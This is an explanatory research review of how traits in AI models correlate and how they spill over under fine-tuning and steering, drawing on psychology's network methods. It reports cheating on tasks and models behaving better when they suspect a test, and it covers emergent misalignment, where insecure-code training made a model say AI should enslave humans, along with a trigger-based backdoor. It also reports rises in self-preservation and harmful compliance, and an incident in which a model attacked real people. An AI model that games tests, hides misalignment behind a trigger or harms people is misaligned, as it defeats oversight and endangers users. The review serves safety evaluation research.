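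Training a model on ordinary text by another model can shift its traits towards those of the writer. In a side experiment, the researchers trained an older Llama model on ordinary answers written by other AI models, without targeting any trait. After training on text by Qwen3-8B, Llama's traits had shifted towards Qwen's, and the shifts had a correlation of 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for text by GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for text by Nemotron, which could be due to chance.

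### Traits that move whatever the target

Some traits change in much the same way under almost any training. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. Drift predicts spillover at 0.58 without any information about which trait they trained for.

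Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between it and its base version. So fine-tuning may undo some of the training that made it an assistant. Neutral examples moved the three traits above in the same directions, but much less (by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34).

Drift may account for part of the study's most striking results. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three AI models. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered care for the user by 0.52. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, fine-tuning for other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average, so much of the rise in compliance may have little to do with cooperation. The rise in self-preservation after training for sentience claims was the largest that any benign trait caused in a harmful one. Self-preservation was also the harmful trait that benign training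 raised most often, so drift may have contributed to that result too.

A developer should worry in either case, and Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning. But a cell is weak evidence that two particular traits are linked until one compares it with the rest of its column.

Drift could also create false edges in a map across many AI models. If some modified copies on a public leaderboard have had more fine-tuning than others, they will have drifted further, so they will claim sentience more often, refuse less often and show less care for the user. Those three traits would then correlate even if none affected another.

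### Effects that run one way

Hunter and colleagues tested whether spillovers between traits are symmetric, as the edges of a partial correlation network are. For each pair of traits, they predicted the effect of A on B from the effect of B on A. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.56 under reinforcement learning but only 0.18 under fine-tuning.

The effect of changing one trait on another can be much larger than the reverse effect. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Fine-tuning for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but fine-tuning for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and fine-tuning for narcissism left spitefulness almost unchanged. A symmetric network would hide these differences because it has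 only one line for each pair of traits.

Some asymmetries arise for reasons other than one trait influencing another. If an AI model already scores near zero on a trait, training can raise the trait but hardly lower it. The researchers allowed for this by leaving out near-zero effects on such traits. Their symmetry test does not, however, remove asymmetries caused by drift, the change that occurs whichever trait is trained. Suppose any training raises A by 0.7 and lowers B by 0.7, and neither trait affects the other. Training for A will then lower B by 0.7, while training for B will raise A by 0.7, so the table would look strongly asymmetric although the traits are unrelated. Subtracting each column's average before testing for symmetry would distinguish drift from influence.

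*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme asymmetries. The researchers steered three small AI models, which means they added a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity while it wrote. They steered around 50 behaviours in each model, at five strengths, and scored every answer on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. Among the pairs where steering either behaviour significantly changed the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

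No single edge could represent that pair. The pair resembles the earlier example of fatigue and rest, in which two opposite effects cancel and leave no edge. Ong and colleagues measured the side effects again with a separate set of prompts, and the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, so most of the side effects are unlikely to be noise. They also found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour it affects, much as with drift.

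### Do AI traits go together as human traits do?

If AI models learned human personality from human writing, correlations between traits in people might predict how fine-tuning a model on one trait changes its other traits. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build a table of the expected effects from published personality research. These predictions correlated with the actual effects of fine-tuning at 0.32, and at 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest evidence in humans.

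The comparison is indirect, because Claude estimated most of the human correlations from a few broad factors instead of taking each from data. Claude also predicted about as well without any theory, so the human findings did not improve on its general judgement. The worst errors concerned cooperation, where the table predicted more care and less harm, but the researchers measured less care and more harm.

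*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* compared how the Big Five traits change together under steering with how they go together in people. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (low neuroticism) tend to go together, and so do extraversion and openness. Steering reproduced these relations in only 46% of the cases that could be tested, and no AI model showed all of them. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in ten AI models, but conscientiousness and neuroticism moved in opposite directions, as expected, in only one.

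Hunter and colleagues also looked for factors among the altered copies themselves. For each AI model they had 73 to 89 successful runs, and they treated each run as a respondent with scores on 19 traits. Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy.
- Agreeableness and care for the user, opposed to punitiveness and spitefulness.
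- Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

All three factors appeared in each AI model. The similarity of their loadings was at least 0.92, on a scale where 1 is identical. With shuffled data, it rarely exceeded 0.58.

Sycophancy and power-seeking had loadings of 0.73 and 0.81 on the first factor, which alone would make them correlate at about 0.59 across the altered copies. Self-preservation belonged to no factor. Petrova and Burden also found that it stood apart from the general factor across released AI models. In this study, that may be because many kinds of training raised self-preservation, and the researchers removed those average increases when they subtracted each method's average effect before the analysis.

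The researchers decided what each of these respondents would be like, so a different list of target traits could produce different factors. The rows are also related, since the same trait appears up to four times under different methods. When the researchers kept only the 14 to 18 runs per AI model in which fine-tuning had raised a trait, the data supported just one or two factors.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

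The best-known spillover came from a much narrower change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The altered AI model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker AI models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

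In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the examples explicitly asked for such code, for instance for teaching. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples makes the difference. A model trained on these examples and one trained on the original examples could therefore have similar scores for writing insecure code but very different scores for other traits.

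Another control showed that compliance with harmful requests and broad misalignment can occur separately. AI models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Those trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests but gave hostile or deceptive answers to other prompts. In a further experiment, misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so an evaluator who averaged scores over ordinary prompts would miss it.

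The mechanism behind this spillover remains uncertain. Betley and colleagues discuss work by Wang and colleagues, who found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, which later becomes active on unrelated questions. If this feature causes the spillover, then a common factor produces both insecure code and hostility, and the training strengthens that factor.

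Claims of consciousness may work in a similar way. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by James Chua and colleagues, *The Consciousness Cluster*, which found that AI models induced to claim sentience also make related claims about themselves. An AI model that has learned to play a conscious machine might well say that it wants to survive. The self-preservation test scored short written answers, so it does not show whether the model would resist a shutdown if it could.

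### Similar directions do not prove influence

Some researchers look for links between traits in an AI model's internal activity. They record this activity on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that suppress it, then take the average difference. The result, called a direction, is a list of numbers that they can add to the activity to steer the trait. Similar directions for two traits do not alone show that one trait contributes to the other.

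Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared the direction for sycophancy with the directions for six personality traits in four small AI models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the extraversion direction. They suggest that a trait with a highly similar direction may be a major contributor to sycophancy, but they describe this as preliminary and had not yet run the steering experiments that would test it.

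The similarity between two traits' steering directions is a poor guide to whether steering one trait changes the other, because an AI model processes its internal activity further before it writes anything. In a simplified model whose internal state is two numbers, steering trait A could add 1 to the first number and steering trait B could add 1 to the second. These directions are at right angles, so their similarity is zero. If later processing adds 0.8 times the first number to the second, and the final values determine how strongly A and B appear, then steering A raises B by 0.8, while steering B has no effect on A.

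Steering one trait can also leave another unchanged even when their directions are similar. For example, if the direction for A is (1, 0) and the direction for B is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.6. Steering A changes only the first number, so if later processing leaves both numbers as they are and only the second affects B, steering A has no effect on B.

The experiments support this reasoning. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They predicted side effects better by estimating, from ordinary text, how later layers transform a direction. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

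In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested steering before and after making all five trait directions exactly perpendicular. Before the change, steering Llama-3-8B towards openness rather than away from it raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. Afterwards, the figures were 2.9 and 3.0. One AI judge scored every trait, so a halo effect may have inflated the side effects, but making the directions perpendicular clearly did not prevent them. Conversely, *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness, although the directions for the two traits overlap.

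A direction can predict a trait well without influencing it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found directions for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools in the same layer of one AI model. Each explained about 79% of the variance between prompts written to bring out high and low levels of its trait. Steering along the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but steering along the risk-taking direction only made it ask the user fewer questions and did not make it act more boldly.

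Yap also concluded that five nearly perpendicular directions all control one underlying disposition to act independently. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Yap counted an AI model as autonomous if it didn't ask the user anything, even if it had stopped using its tools altogether. The directions for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on this measure, but they mostly suppressed activity.

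### Steering sycophancy

A direction that changes a trait may not be the one the AI model normally uses. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment, steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100.

They then gave the AI model paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one asking for the opposite. While the model followed the first instruction, they took the part of its internal state at one layer that lay along the sycophancy direction and replaced it with the value from the second instruction. This removed only 30% of the difference between the two instructions in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing the whole internal state at that layer removed 81%. Most of the difference produced by the instructions therefore lay outside the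 direction that steering uses.

This limits what a steering experiment can show about spillover. It measures the effects of pushing an AI model along one direction, and sycophancy that comes from an instruction or from training may have different side effects. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the directions that change what an AI model says about its risk-taking are separate from those that change the risks it takes, so a spillover may change a self-report score without changing behaviour.

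Still, altering an AI model gives information that a correlation cannot. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small AI models play 275 characters and compared each character's agreeableness with how often it endorsed the user's opinions. The correlation was positive and significant in nine AI models, reaching 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Yet playing almost any character made Llama less sycophantic, and its average sycophancy fell from 0.36 with no character to 0.05 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation could not show this drop because it only compares characters with each other.

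### The comparison nobody has made

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have scored a set of released AI models on the traits in a spillover table and checked whether the traits that vary together across models are the ones that move together in the table. Ong and colleagues come closest, but their comparison is within single AI models. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in their steering effects. In answers from the same models without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for 9–10%. Noise may explain part of the gap, because each steering effect is an average of up to 1,920 answers, and single answers vary much more. But the result suggests that traits that move together under steering need not vary together in normal use.

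Hunter and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could give the same 24 tests to released AI models. Comparing the results would help determine why two traits go together.

| Explanation | Correlation across AI models | Spillover beyond drift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train for both traits together | yes | none |
| One trait influences the other | yes | at least one way |
| One internal disposition affects both | yes | both ways, if training changes that disposition |
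| Developers correct the side effect before release | weak or none | yes |

Spillovers are total effects, so the natural comparison is with plain correlations. To compare them with the edges of a network, researchers would first have to work out the direct effects. If effects simply add up and there are no loops, this takes one calculation. Divide each row of the spillover table by the change in its own target, so that the diagonal is 1, and call the result T. The direct effects are then

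I − T⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For the earlier chain from sycophancy through dishonesty to power-seeking, the calculation returns the two direct effects of 0.5 and replaces the indirect effect of 0.25 with zero.

The answer would be unreliable with the present data. The calculation assumes that training for one trait changes the others only through that trait, but training examples that carry several traits change them directly. Drift would appear as false direct effects. The failed runs leave rows empty, and one run per condition is too few to estimate how much each cell would vary if the training were repeated. Scoring noise is probably a smaller problem, because a second judge agreed closely with the first on a sample of 1,200 answers (a correlation of 0.92), though people only spot-checked the scores.

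Plain correlations would be a better place to start. Cooperation and compliance with harmful requests would make a good pair to test. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance in all three AI models, but the two traits could well correlate negatively across released AI models, because a careful developer probably trains an assistant both to cooperate and to refuse harmful requests. A developer who trusted that correlation would expect more cooperation training to make an AI model safer.

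## Does a map drawn across many AI models describe a single one, or the next one?

A map drawn across AI models describes how they differ, but a developer wants to know what happens inside one model, and an evaluator often wants to know about a model that does not exist yet. Psychologists have found that applying a group result to one person in it is risky, even when the group is large and the measurements are good.

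### Fast typists and fast typing

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. The table gives invented figures for three typists, in words per minute and mistakes per page.

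| Typist | Slower than usual | Usual speed | Faster than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words, 8 mistakes | 40 words, 9 mistakes | 50 words, 10 mistakes |
| Intermediate | 50 words, 5 mistakes | 60 words, 6 mistakes | 70 words, 7 mistakes |
| Expert | 70 words, 2 mistakes | 80 words, 3 mistakes | 90 words, 4 mistakes |

Speed and mistakes correlate at +1 within each typist but at −1 across the three typists' averages. A researcher who tested many such typists once each, at whatever speed they happened to be typing, would find a correlation of about −0.71, because a single measurement mixes differences between people with changes within them. Someone who saw only that figure might advise typists to speed up to make fewer mistakes.

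In maps of AI dispositions, differences between models are less mixed with variation within each model, because evaluators average many answers. Petrova and Burden had about 24 scenarios for each behaviour, and averaging over them removes much of the variation within each model, so their correlations mainly describe differences between models. Two behaviours that are correlated across models could be related in the opposite direction within any one model.

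### When a group result must hold for each member

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar used a theorem about ergodic processes to work out when results from a group must also hold for its members. A process is ergodic if following one member for a long time gives the same averages, spreads and correlations as observing many members at one moment. This requires every member to follow the same statistical pattern, and that pattern to stay the same over time. People rarely meet either condition, because they differ from each other and they learn, age, fall ill and recover.

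Ergodicity is a strict standard, and some findings carry over to individuals without it. If exercise lifted everyone's mood, and people who exercised more were also happier, the group correlation would have the same sign as the relation within each person, even if people's average moods differed widely. So researchers have to check each relation separately.

Fisher and colleagues did this with six existing datasets in which people had repeatedly answered the same questions or had the same bodily signals recorded. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated correlations over time for each person. They also took one rating from each person to form a snapshot of the group, and repeated this 78 times.

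| Pair of symptoms | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Individual people's correlations between mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Results from the other datasets were more mixed. In four of the nine comparisons, all between positive and negative emotions, the average within-person correlation was close to the group correlation. But in all nine, correlations varied more from person to person than from snapshot to snapshot, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

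That factor somewhat overstates the problem. The snapshots all contain largely the same people, so their correlations should vary little, whereas the individual correlations come from different people. A more informative test is whether individuals differ by more than chance. With about 130 ratings per person and correlations around 0.40, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation was 0.22, and it hardly changed after the researchers removed the similarity between successive ratings. Most of the variation therefore reflects real differences between people.

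*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a study in which Molenaar and Campbell analysed single individuals' repeated answers to Big Five questions and found that the number of factors differed from person to person. If AI models vary in the same way, a factor found across 24 models may be absent within some of them.

### Networks from daily diaries

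Psychologists have responded by estimating networks from repeated measurements. For *Within- and across-day patterns of interplay between depressive symptoms* (2021), Ebrahimi, Burger and colleagues recruited 1,706 Norwegian adults to answer 17 questions every evening for 40 days. They estimated three networks from the answers. One shows which symptoms predict others the next day, one shows which symptoms rise and fall together on the same day, and one compares people's averages. Feeling helpless about one's problems had the strongest influence on the next day's depressive symptoms.

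The method needs many diaries from each participant, so Ebrahimi and colleagues kept only the 1,368 people who had completed at least 30. They also had to remove trends, because two symptoms that both decline over six weeks will correlate even if neither affects the other. The arrows in their network are averages over all these people. A network for one person would have 17 × 17 = 289 possible arrows from one day to the next, including those from a symptom to itself, but at most 40 evenings of data to estimate them.

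### What can vary within one AI model

If the developer does not update an AI model, the same prompt will produce the same distribution of answers next month. An unchanged model is therefore stable over time, which is the condition people find hardest to meet. It remains doubtful whether different AI models follow the same pattern.

This stability also means that an AI model has no day-to-day changes to record, so the evaluator has to choose what to vary. Each choice gives a different network.

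| What varies | One row of the table | Meaning of a positive edge between sycophancy and power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | One setting, such as medical advice | Settings that bring out flattery also bring out power-seeking |
| Persona | One character that the AI model plays | It plays flatterers as power-hungry |
| Language | One language | It seeks more power in the languages in which it flatters more |
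| Sampling run | One repetition of the same tests | Runs that happen to be more flattering also happen to show more power-seeking |
| Training checkpoint | One saved stage of training | The two traits change together during training |

None of these networks has to match the others, or the network across AI models. The one based on sampling runs may have no edges, since Ali found no pattern in independently drawn answers from a single AI model. Training checkpoints are the closest equivalent to a person's development, but the problem of trends is extreme there. Most dispositions that a developer trains for will improve from the first checkpoint to the last, so nearly all of them will correlate.

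Random variation between runs can also hide real structure. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated safe and unsafe answers that depended on a single underlying trait. The first principal component accounted for only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

### The same two traits in 13 AI models

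The clearest evidence that relations between dispositions differ across AI models comes from Shah and colleagues, who had 13 small models play 275 characters. The correlation between the characters' agreeableness and their sycophancy ranged from 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. In between, it was 0.80 in Granite 3.3 2B, 0.40 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B and −0.29 in Yi 6B.

The 13 correlations average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.46, twice what Fisher and colleagues found among people for mood and worry. Sampling error explains very little of this spread, because each correlation is computed across 275 characters, which keeps its standard error at 0.06 or less.

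Shah and colleagues also published each AI model's average scores, so we can compare the relation across AI models with the relation within them. Across the 13 models, average agreeableness and average sycophancy correlate at 0.69. A researcher with only these averages would conclude that agreeable AI models are sycophantic.

This result depends on three AI models, Yi 6B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B, which have the highest averages on both traits. Within each of these models, the correlation between the traits is negative or zero. Qwen agreed with every opinion whatever character it played, so its sycophancy could not vary. Without these three, the correlation across the remaining ten models is −0.12, although it is positive within nine of the ten. So the correlation across all thirteen has the same sign as the correlation within most of them only because it includes three models in which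 the relation is absent or reversed.

A likely explanation is that the three are bad at playing characters. Their agreeableness ratings had standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.09 across the 275 characters, compared with about 0.2 for most of the others. An AI model that gives every character a middling rating and tends to agree with users will score fairly high on both traits. The correlation of 0.69 would then mostly reflect the difference between AI models that can play a role and those that can't.

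These AI models are small, and the characters' traits are not the models' own dispositions. Larger AI models may resemble each other more. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three AI models, the spillovers correlated at 0.71 across the three, which suggests that some relations within AI models are widely shared.

### Refusals in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI models refuse harmful requests in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations, most of them the same few models at different randomness settings. Earlier studies had found AI models to be less safe in languages with little training data. Many of the GPT configurations fit this pattern, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok and all 4 DeepSeek configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0%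 of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it had misunderstood the requests, and found that misunderstandings changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. So the pattern depends on the prompts as well as on the AI model.

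The study shows that the scores behind a node can change with the language, but it covers only one disposition, so it does not show whether the edges between dispositions change too. An evaluator who tested only in English would see a larger gap between Grok and the other AI models than one who tested in Bengali, and that gap would affect every edge of the node.

Other parts of the structure were more stable. AI models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, and one factor dominated the data, though less clearly on the second set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also left out a whole language and predicted which answers in that language would be safe. Their predictions scored 0.875, compared with 0.940 when no language was left out, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An AI model's general tendency to refuse therefore predicts its behaviour in an untested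 language fairly well.

### The next generation

Evaluators could run the same kind of test across generations by leaving out the newest AI models and predicting their scores from the older ones. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether a whole structure of dispositions found in one generation of AI models holds in the next. The question is pressing because developers replace their models within months, and an evaluator may need most of that time to collect the data for a map.

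One experiment suggests that a link between dispositions can change from one version of a model to the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempts AI models to cheat. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. A map would show almost no link between "reacts to being tested" and "cheats" for the older version and a strong one for the newer. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

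Developers do not assume stability either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that an AI model's propensities might change suddenly with scale.

With so few AI models tested so far, only a drastic change in structure would be detectable. If Petrova and Burden's 24 models were split into 12 older and 12 newer ones, the difference between the two groups' correlations would have a standard error of about 0.47 on Fisher's z scale. A correlation of 0.54 among the older models would have to fall to about −0.3 among the newer ones for the difference to be statistically significant.

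Correlations can also disappear because the tests have become too easy. If every new AI model gets nearly full marks for honesty, honesty scores can no longer correlate with anything, just as Qwen's sycophancy scores could not. Honesty itself may still vary in ways that a harder test would detect.

### When an AI model suspects a test

Nearly all the scores in these maps come from tests, and AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI models possible to oversee are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a finding also reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*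 (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that this awareness rose in Chinese AI models from near zero to almost the American level within a few months.

An AI model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, for which Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during safety audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

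*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six AI models in the study did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted their success rates in opposite directions. This may be why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since that line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

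A map can be wrong about which traits go together if AI models differ in how often they suspect a test or in how they react. If they all did both alike, the map could still be right about which traits go together, even if it was wrong about their levels. Suppose four older models deceive users and take forbidden shortcuts at rates of either 20% or 40% in real use, with one model for each of the four combinations. The two traits are then unrelated. Four newer models have the same rates in real use, but they recognise tests and cut both behaviours to a fifth of those rates during them, about the size of the drop in Fable 5.2. In test scores from all eight models, deception and shortcuts correlate at 0.73.

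A column that accurately recorded whether each AI model recognises tests would remove this false edge. In practice the column would be incomplete, because an AI model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the earlier smoking example showed how much of a false edge survives when the control variable is badly measured. Recognition also depends on the item. If AI models adjust their behaviour mainly in tests with an obvious purpose, those tests will form a cluster even if they were written to measure different dispositions.

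The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer AI models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a replayed security test. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could produce the same scores.

Evaluators should still count bad behaviour when the AI model thought the situation was unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its test, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting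 such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Good behaviour by an AI model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of alignment, because the model might have acted differently in real use.

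## Which safeguards from psychology transfer, and what must be changed?

Psychologists have developed safeguards against most of the failures of their network models. Several would work almost unchanged for mapping AI dispositions, but others depend on something AI models lack, such as respondents who are independent of one another.

| Failure | With AI models | Safeguard in psychology | Change needed |
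|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges do not return in a new sample | More severe, because AI models are few and related | Bootstrapped intervals, simulated replication rates | Resample and simulate whole families |
| Centrality ranks are unstable | More severe, for the same reason | Correlation stability coefficient | Drop whole families |
| Regularisation removes real edges | More severe, given a broad general factor | Unregularised estimates, Bayes factors | Use few nodes |
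| Single questions are noisy | Milder, because AI models can answer any number | Several questions per node | None |
| Two nodes measure the same thing | Similar | Merge overlapping items | None |
| Respondents favour one end of the scale | More severe | Balance forward and reverse items | Score behaviour instead of self-reports |
| One rater's taste affects every node | More severe | Several raters | Score different nodes with different judges |
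| A common cause looks like direct links | Similar | Compare with a factor model | Compare them on held-out developers |
| Researchers read edges as causes | Milder, because they can alter an AI model | Treat edges as hypotheses | Test the edge by experiment |
| Selection distorts the edges | Similar | Report how respondents entered the sample | Limit claims to released AI models |
| Group results do not fit the individual | Similar | Measure each person repeatedly | Vary the situation within one AI model |
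| The population changes | More severe, because new AI models appear within months | Replicate in new samples | Repeat for each generation |
| Respondents recognise the test | More severe | No standard safeguard in network studies | Use realistic tasks and measure recognition |

### Choosing the nodes first

There are more than 38 million ways to choose eight of the 37 behaviours that Petrova and Burden tested. Each choice could give a different network, so an analyst who tries several sets and publishes the clearest result may be publishing a chance pattern. As in psychology, the remedy is to register the nodes, the scoring rules and the expected edges before collecting the data.

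Existing scores can help researchers choose which dispositions to include as nodes, since a disposition is useful only if AI models differ in it. In Petrova and Burden's data, average sycophancy scores ranged from 2.81 to 4.95 out of 5. Scores for evaluation awareness averaged 4.83, leaving little variation to correlate. On 27 of the 904 scenarios, all 24 AI models received the same score.

Merging duplicate items needs no change either. Evaluators should identify duplicates by reading the scenarios as well as calculating their overlap. They should merge them before seeing the network, because a later merger could be a way of removing an unwelcome edge.

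### Evidence for each edge

Inclusion Bayes factors would distinguish edges in a map that are probably absent from edges for which the data are inconclusive. *Bayesian Analysis of Cross-Sectional Networks* presents two free tools for calculating them, the R package easybgm and a menu-based version in the statistics program JASP.

The usual calculation treats every row as independent, so it overstates the evidence when some of the AI models are related. By the approximation for two traits given earlier, an observed correlation of 0.3 among 120 independent AI models gives a Bayes factor of about 26, which is strong evidence. If the 120 are related and provide only as much information as 80 independent models, the factor is about 5. If they provide only as much as 40, it is about 1, which is no evidence either way. A cautious analyst would repeat the calculation with one AI model per family.

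### How many edges should return?

Researchers can estimate the expected replication rate before collecting data. Epskamp's *Network Estimation Performance* describes a function for this in the bootnet package, replicationSimulator. The researcher supplies an assumed true network and a sample size. The function draws two independent samples, estimates a network from each and checks how well the second network replicates the first. By default it does this 100 times for each sample size.

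Choosing the assumed network is the difficult part. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) suggests taking one from an earlier study and re-estimating its edges without the penalty, because shrunken edges would make the true effects look too weak. Its example uses data on 20 trauma symptoms from 221 people. In the simulations, estimation with a sample of 250 detected more than 70% of the true edges. The network estimated from only 50 of the actual participants had no edges.

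Evaluators have no earlier network of AI dispositions to simulate from, but they could use several candidates, such as one produced by a single common factor and one with only a few edges. Bootnet accepts any function that generates data, and evaluators would need one that produces families of AI models, because the built-in generators produce unrelated respondents.

A formula gives a quicker answer. The R package GGMnonreg, as documented in *Expected Network Replicability*, calculates the probability that one study will detect a given edge, then raises it to the power of the number of studies. If one study has a 74% chance of finding an edge, two studies of the same size will both find it 0.74² = 55% of the time. *Learning to Live With Sampling Variability* applied this method to various psychological datasets and found that their replicability was consistent with the predictions.

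The table gives the results for studies worth 80 independent AI models, with one test per edge at the 5% level.

| True edge | 8 dispositions: one study finds it | Both studies find it | 37 dispositions: one study finds it | Both studies find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 16% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 52% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 89% | 78% | 61% |

Failing to replicate an edge of 0.2 would therefore be weak evidence against it, even in the smaller network. Researchers should calculate these rates before a replication study. Otherwise, both sides can claim that the result supports them, as they did in psychology in 2017.

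### What to publish

*Reporting Standards for Psychological Network Analyses in Cross-Sectional Data* (Burger, Isvoranu and colleagues, 2022) says that every network study should report, among other things, how respondents entered the sample, how many remained in the analysis, how the researchers chose and combined variables, what data were missing, and how precise the estimates are. Studies should also report software versions, because updates can change the default settings and therefore the network.

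Other items apply only to studies that make a particular kind of claim. If the centrality ranking is unstable, Burger and colleagues recommend reporting that it was calculated but not interpreting it. They also suggest comparing the sign of each edge with that of the plain correlation between the same two variables. A reversal may mean the network controls for a common effect of the two, as in the earlier example of flattery and optimism.

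For AI models, the list needs a few additions:

- the exact version of each AI model, its developer and its family
- the scaffold and sampling settings
- the treatment of refusals
- the judge's version and instructions.

When data are missing, bootnet by default calculates each correlation from the respondents who have both scores, then uses the average number of respondents per pair as the sample size. In a table with old and new benchmarks, some correlations could come from a handful of AI models while the software uses a much larger sample size.

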